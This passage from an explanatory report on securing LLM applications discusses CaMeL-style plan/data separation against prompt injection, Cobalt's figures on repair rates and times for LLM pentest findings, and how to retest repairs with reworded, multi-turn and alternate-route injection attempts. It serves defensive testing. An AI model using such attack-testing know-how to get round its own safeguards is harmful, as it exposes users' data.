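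Separate channels made the agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without security policies, which may explain why they did not see the collapse reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*. A strong model may cope with separating plans from data, while strict policies also block much of the legitimate work. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the studies used different tests. The lack of policies also means that the 0.0% covers only attacks that change an agent's plan, and attacks that change only the data may still succeed.

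Other successors try to reduce these drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that RANDORI, a related design, achieved near-perfect security without losing usefulness. Other researchers should test this result before owners rely on it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before payment, and software can check a plan against these rules before it runs. CaMeL checks its policies only at each tool call, so it may block a plan that is already half finished. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL's plans are hard to check in advance because they use a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to predict where data will go.

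For many features, this is more than the owner needs. The furniture shop can protect its order records with the ownership check alone. A design like CaMeL is more useful for an assistant like Leila's, which has to read strangers' emails, search private ones and send replies.

### How many findings owners repair

Cobalt's figures suggest that owners leave most of their serious LLM findings unresolved. In its 2025 report, they had resolved 21%, the lowest rate for any kind of test. The rate for serious findings of all kinds was 69%, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), which analyses Cobalt's data. In Cobalt's 2026 figures, the rate for LLM findings rose to 38.4%, still the lowest, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces that let programs communicate. Cobalt describes this as two unrepaired LLM findings for every repaired one, but the ratio is closer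 to 1.6 to one.

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, blames flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, he advises companies to limit the damage by blocking access to data instead of waiting for the provider to fix the model.

The way testers word findings may also lower the share that get repaired. An owner can't fully repair a finding called "prompt injection", and may leave it open even after removing every dangerous tool. If the finding is instead worded as "injected text can expose other customers' orders", the owner can close it once the server checks that each order belongs to the customer requesting it.

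The time to repair a serious LLM finding rose from 19 days to 36, but Cobalt's publications are inconsistent about whether these figures are means or medians. The 2025 LLM report calls the 19 days a mean, while the 2026 article calls both figures medians. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) expands MTTR as "mean time to resolution".

The repair times are almost certainly medians. The 2025 LLM report used the same test data as Cobalt's 2025 general report, and Cyentia Institute gives the general report's repair times as medians. The download page for Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) also defines MTTR as "median time to resolve". A few year-long repairs could have raised a mean from 19 to 36 days but would hardly change a median.

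Both figures count only the findings that owners repaired. Slower repairs would be a sign of progress if Cobalt is right that teams fixed the easy flaws first and have now moved on to harder ones, which need architectural changes, work with vendors or retraining.

The median repair time can rise as owners repair more findings, even if none of the original repairs took longer. Suppose owners repair 21 of 100 serious findings. The median is the time of the 11th fastest repair, here 19 days. Owners later repair 17 more, each taking longer than any of the first 21. The median is now halfway between the 19th and 20th fastest times, which could be 36 days.

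But the extra repairs could be slow without being hard. If a one-hour change waits two months for a developer, it counts as a two-month repair. The 2026 data may also include findings from several years ago that owners have only just closed, and those would raise the median however simple the repair was. Separating these explanations would require a breakdown by type of repair, which Cobalt's article doesn't give.

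Comparison with other software doesn't suggest that LLM repairs are unusually hard either. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of all kinds. This is a median across organisations rather than findings, so the comparison is inexact, but LLM repairs seem to have gone from unusually fast to ordinary in speed. Cobalt's explanation is plausible but unproven. The rise in the share of findings repaired is better evidence of progress than the rise in repair time.

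Cobalt prefers to measure the half-life, the number of days it takes to repair half of all findings, including those still open. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life is 10 days among the best tenth of organisations and 249 among the worst. Because open findings count, an owner can't improve the half-life by fixing a few easy flaws quickly and ignoring the rest.

### Testing the repair

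A retest should check that the repair stops the attack, including versions the developer didn't see, and that the feature still works for customers. For the courier finding, it could include these tests.

| Test | Example | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The tester's exact prompt, from an ordinary account | No address in the reply or the tool result |
| New wording | The recipient's daughter, Portuguese, a request over several messages | The same |
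| Other routes | The mobile app, a direct request to the server, a question about old complaints | The same |
| Legitimate requests | Maria asks where her own order is going, or reports a torn label | A correct and useful answer |

The tester needs the server log for this, because the model may merely decline to repeat an address that the lookup still returns.

The tester should supply the new wordings and keep them from the developer during the repair. Otherwise, the developer may adjust a filter until it blocks those messages and little else. Some tests should be full conversations, because Cobalt warns that automated tools sending single messages miss attacks that take several turns. In its survey, 78% of security teams reported that purely automated scans had missed critical flaws. Cobalt sells testing by people, so it benefits from that result, but the problem also appears in the case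 of the fintech analysis tool, which exposed restricted data only after several intermediate steps.

How many times a test should be repeated depends on the kind of repair. The ownership check returns the same result every time for the same account and order, so repeating the courier prompt 300 times would add little. A tester can instead call the lookup directly with a few combinations of accounts and orders, then read the code.

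Retesting a filter or a new line in the system prompt takes many attempts. If the original attack worked 15% of the time and the repair does nothing, there is still about a 20% chance that ten attempts will all fail. Rarer attacks take more attempts to retest.

A test of the repair also needs enough legitimate requests. The shop could save 200 ordinary messages and compare the replies before and after the repair. If the courier filter blocks six of those messages, about 3% of similar customers may no longer get help, which is a good reason to use the ownership check instead.

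A repair can also stop working after the finding is closed. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and then adjusted the model. Adding an agent can also open a new route between protected parts of a system, as in the Slack example.

| Change | What it could undo | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Refusals and resistance to injections | Every attack that only training, prompt wording or a filter stops |
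| Edited system prompt | Topic limits, or the removal of secrets | Attacks on those limits, and a search of the prompt for passwords |
| New tool or agent | Ownership checks and limits on sending data out | Access from two accounts, and injections that pass through the whole system |
| New source of documents | Permission filters, or the assumption that nobody outside can write to them | Searches from accounts with different rights, and injections placed in the documents |

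The shop can run the ownership tests automatically with every software release, since they take seconds and don't need a model. It can save the longer tests for changes that could affect their results. If the shop uses another company's model, it should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, so the model doesn't change between tests without the shop knowing.
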